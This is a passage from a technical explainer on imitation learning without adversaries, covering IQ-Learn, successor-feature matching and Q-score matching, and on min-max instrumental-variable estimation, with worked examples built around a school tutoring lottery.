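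$$\pi_Q(a\,|\,s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}},\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}.$$

For example, if two actions have values of $\log 3$ and 0, the policy chooses them 75 and 25 per cent of the time. $V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$. The reward also follows from $Q$, as the difference between the value now and the discounted value of the next state $s'$:

$$r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

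Now substitute both formulas into the game. Under the softmax policy, $Q(s,a)-\log\pi_Q(a\,|\,s)$ equals $V(s)$ for every action. The reward plus entropy bonus at each step is therefore $V(s)-\gamma V(s')$ on average. When we add up the discounted steps, every value cancels except that of the starting state $s_0$, which leaves

$$\max_Q\;\mathbb{E}_E[r_Q]-\psi(r_Q)-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)].$$

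The objective no longer includes a minimisation over policies. Garg and colleagues prove that it is concave in $Q$ under a condition on the penalty. Their usual penalty, on squared rewards, meets this condition only while rewards stay below a limit. The objective is not concave in the weights of a network that represents $Q$.

The same cancellation along the expert's trajectories reduces the objective without the penalty to $\mathbb{E}_E[\log\pi_Q(a\,|\,s)]$, the average log-probability of the expert's actions, which cloning also maximises. In the exact objective, the penalty is therefore the only difference between IQ-Learn and cloning. In practice, the online version also differs by estimating the last term from states that the learner has visited. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) adds that shifting all the $Q$-values in a state by the same amount leaves this average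 log-probability unchanged. The penalty therefore determines which reward is recovered from the many that explain the expert equally well, with no guarantee that it is the true one.

### How well does IQ-Learn imitate?

Garg and colleagues compared the methods on five simulated robots, using one or ten full demonstrations.

| Task | GAIL, 1 | IQ-Learn, 1 | Cloning, 10 | GAIL, 10 | IQ-Learn, 10 | Expert |
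|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,546 | 1,345 | 3,322 | 3,529 | 3,533 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,080 | 5,077 | 2,701 | 4,280 | 5,154 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,014 | 5,134 | 3,730 | 4,417 | 5,212 | 5,274 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 4,363 | 2,272 | 3,997 | 4,683 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 5,227 | 2,057 | 372 | 5,288 | 5,313 |

With one demonstration, IQ-Learn came close to the expert on every robot. On Atari games with 20 demonstrations, it scored 19 on Pong, compared with the expert's 21, and 320 on Breakout, compared with the expert's 376. GAIL was still near random on these games after a million steps.

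The gap on Humanoid may overstate the benefit of removing the adversary, since GAIL matched the expert on that task in Ho and Ermon's tests. Ho and Ermon used more demonstrations and 75 million steps of practice, whereas Garg and colleagues ran a standard library version of GAIL.

The robot experiments also don't test the pure single-function method. Robot actions are continuous, so the sum in the softmax becomes an integral that is too hard to compute. A second network therefore approximates the policy, and training alternates between it and $Q$. The policy network still lowers the objective that $Q$ raises, but it now has a known target, the softmax of the current $Q$. This version needed slowly changing copies of the value network to keep training stable. *LS-IQ* (2023) later applied the reward penalty to a mixture of expert and learner data instead of expert data alone, which bounds the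 rewards and made learning steadier.

Other groups have had less favourable results with IQ-Learn and similar methods. Chirra and colleagues describe the record as mixed and say that adversarial methods often do as well or better.

The online version of IQ-Learn still needs to interact with the environment. An offline version uses only the demonstrations, and it matched the expert on Acrobot, a simple swinging task, with one demonstration. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) also notes that imitation does not always require interaction, since offline cloning can succeed.

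### Matching the expert's features

*Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the adversary's best response, whereas IQ-Learn has one for the policy's. The method, successor-feature matching, restricts rewards to linear functions of a list of features, $r(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$ with $\|w\|\le1$. Let $\psi_E$ and $\psi_\pi$ be the expected discounted totals of these features for the expert and the learner. The adversary's best choice of $w$, written $w^*$, is the difference $\psi_E-\psi_\pi$ scaled to length 1, as with a linear GAN critic.

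Suppose the features are speed and height, with totals of $(8,3)$ for the expert and $(5,7)$ for the learner. Then $w^*=(0.6,-0.8)$, so the learner earns more reward for moving faster and staying lower. The program recomputes the reward as the learner's totals change.

Ho and Ermon had already tested a critic of this kind with fixed features. It did well on Hopper but scored −2,053 on Ant with four demonstrations, far below a random policy's −70. Jain and colleagues instead learn the features during training, using a network that predicts the next state from the current features and action. They also estimate the totals for each state and action, which gives the policy a gradient without a separate value network.

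The comparison covered ten control tasks, with one demonstration, a million steps of practice and ten seeds. Successor-feature matching used only the expert's states, not its actions, so it could in principle learn from video or motion capture. Its average score was 16 per cent above its competitors'. It also outperformed cloning and IQ-Learn, which both had access to the expert's actions. Its performance hardly changed when a weaker reinforcement-learning algorithm trained the policies, while the adversarial methods did considerably worse.

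Jain and colleagues also tried training the features adversarially. These features did well, but not as well as those from next-state prediction, and they required a gradient penalty. Successor-feature matching still needs interaction with the environment, and it doesn't solve exploration, because the learner has to come across good behaviour before a reward can reinforce it.

### Recovering the reward in stages

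Regression can also replace the discriminator. *Diffusing States and Matching Scores* (2024) does this with score matching, the training method behind diffusion models. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also removes the alternation between reward and policy updates.

They first train a diffusion model on the expert's actions. The model estimates how the log-probability of an action changes when the action changes slightly. Under a softmax policy, $\log\pi(a\,|\,s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, and $V$ does not depend on the action, so

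$$\nabla_a\log\pi(a\,|\,s)=\nabla_aQ(s,a).$$

The rest is a chain of separate fits:

1. Fit a network $Q$ to these slopes, and compute $V$ from it.
2. Estimate an offset for each state, because the slopes don't determine the overall level of $Q$.
3. Compute the reward $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$, and fit a final network to it.

Each step uses the frozen output of the previous one, so training has no competing players that could cycle. Across six tasks and five seeds, the recovered rewards had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true ones, compared with 0.66 for an adversarial method called AIRL and 0.53 for IQ-Learn. Training took 41 to 69 per cent less time than the fastest competing method on each task.

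The method produces a reward, so anyone who wants a policy must still train one using that reward. It needs recorded data from a simple reference policy as well as the demonstrations, and its results got worse when Chen and colleagues removed half or three quarters of the demonstrations.

Researchers still use adversaries to train legged robots. In *PDM* (2026), a helper policy follows a reference motion in simulation and supplies examples for adversarial training. The finished controller runs without the reference motion.

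### Causal effects with an instrument

Causal estimation involves a different kind of adversary, used to find evidence that an estimated effect is wrong. Suppose a school wants to know how much an hour of tutoring raises test scores. Motivated pupils may take more tutoring and also score higher for other reasons, so a direct comparison mixes the effect of tutoring with that of motivation. An instrument is something that changes the treatment, affects the outcome only through the treatment, and is unrelated to the other causes of the outcome. A lottery for tutoring vouchers could serve as one.

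Suppose half the pupils win vouchers, and on average winners take two more hours of tutoring and score eight points higher than the other pupils. Winning then has a covariance of 0.5 with hours of tutoring and 2 with scores, so the estimated effect is $2/0.5=4$ points per hour.

The score is $y=\beta w+e$, where $w$ is hours of tutoring, $\beta$ is the effect of each hour and $e$ is everything else. The lottery result $z$ is unrelated to $e$, so $\mathrm{Cov}(z,y)=\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(z,w)$. Ordinary regression of scores on hours gives $\beta+\mathrm{Cov}(w,e)/\mathrm{Var}(w)$. If hours have a variance of 4 and a covariance of 8 with $e$, the regression estimate is 6 points per hour, which is 2 too high.

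The effect need not be a straight line. *Adversarial Generalized Method of Moments* (2018) considers the model $y=h(w)+e$ with an unknown function $h$. The instrument then requires $\mathbb{E}[y-h(w)\,|\,z]=0$: for every value of the instrument, the errors must average to zero. Equivalently, the errors must be uncorrelated with every function $f(z)$. An adversary can search for the function that reveals the largest violation:

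$$\min_h\max_f\;2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-h(w))\,f(z)\big]-\mathbb{E}[f(z)^2].$$

*Minimax Estimation of Conditional Moment Models* (Dikkala, Lewis and Mackey, 2020) describes such problems as zero-sum games between a modeller and an adversary. It proves fast estimation rates when the objective penalises the average square of $f$, as it does here, and the adversary can choose from a rich enough set of functions. The 2022 survey *Instrumental Variables in Causal Inference and Machine Learning* lists eight papers from 2018 to 2020 that use min-max formulations.

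### Linear players give two-stage least squares

Let both players be linear, with $h(w)=\beta\cdot w$ and $f(z)=a\cdot z$, and centre the data. Write $c=\mathbb{E}[zy]$, $M=\mathbb{E}[zw^\top]$ and $S=\mathbb{E}[zz^\top]$. The objective becomes

$$2a^\top(c-M\beta)-a^\top Sa.$$

The adversary's best response is $a=S^{-1}(c-M\beta)$. Substituting it leaves an ordinary least-squares problem in $\beta$, with the solution

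$$\beta=(M^\top S^{-1}M)^{-1}M^\top S^{-1}c.$$

Two-stage least squares is a standard method in econometrics. The first stage predicts the treatment from the instrument by linear regression. The second stage regresses the outcome on that prediction, which contains only the variation in treatment that comes from the instrument.

In the tutoring example, $S=0.25$ and the adversary's best score is $(2-0.5\beta)^2/0.25$. This score is 0 at the correct effect, $\beta=4$, and 4 at the biased estimate, $\beta=6$. Without the penalty on $f$, simultaneous gradient steps would spiral outwards, as they do on $xy$.

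### A kernel adversary gives a ridge-type formula

Zhang, Imaizumi and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Moment Restriction for Instrumental Variable Regression*, let the adversary choose any function in the unit ball of a kernel space. This replaces the penalty on $f$. By the same argument as for the maximum mean discrepancy, the square of the largest violation is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-h(w))\,(y'-h(w'))\,k(z,z')\big],$$

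where $(w,y,z)$ and $(w',y',z')$ are independent samples. The adversary has disappeared, and the modeller minimises a single loss. The loss is large when pupils with similar instrument values have errors in the same direction.

If $h$ also comes from a kernel space, the whole problem has a closed form. Let $K$ contain the kernel values between the $n$ instrument values and $L$ those between the treatments, and write $h(w_i)=(L\alpha)_i$. With a penalty $\lambda\,\alpha^\top L\alpha$ on the complexity of $h$, setting the gradient to zero gives

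$$\alpha=(KL+n^2\lambda I)^{-1}Ky.$$

When $K$ is the identity, this is kernel ridge regression, which ignores the instrument. In the tutoring example, a linear kernel and a penalty of $\lambda\beta^2$ give $\beta=1/(0.25+\lambda)$. The estimate is 4 without a penalty and 3.33 with $\lambda=0.05$.

The formula doesn't depend on a random seed, but it requires tables with $n^2$ entries, which is 10 billion for 100,000 samples. It also can't compensate for a weak instrument. If the instrument's covariance is 2 with the outcome and 0.5 with the treatment, an error of 0.1 in the covariance with the outcome changes the estimated effect by 0.2. If the covariance with the treatment were 0.05, the same error would change the estimate by 2.

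### Where neural adversaries win

*Deep Generalized Method of Moments for Instrumental Variable Analysis* (Bennett, Kallus and Schnabel, 2019) presents DeepGMM, an adversarial method for complex effects and for high-dimensional instruments or treatments. It only matched the best tuned methods in standard settings, but it continued to work in high-dimensional settings where even recent methods failed.

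This pattern makes sense because a neural network can learn which features matter. Two-stage least squares can represent a nonlinear effect only if someone supplies suitable features, and a standard kernel compares images pixel by pixel. But Zhang and colleagues also report advantages for their kernel method on synthetic and real data. Each team found its own method better, so these results don't establish how the two compare on the same high-dimensional problem.

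Choosing between fitted models is harder here than in ordinary prediction. In the tutoring example, the biased slope of 6 predicts scores from hours better than the correct slope of 4, so a test of predictive accuracy would select the wrong model. A fixed kernel loss can be computed on held-out data to compare all the models on the same scale. The loss from a neural adversary also depends on how well that adversary has trained, so a low value can mean either a good model or a poorly trained adversary.
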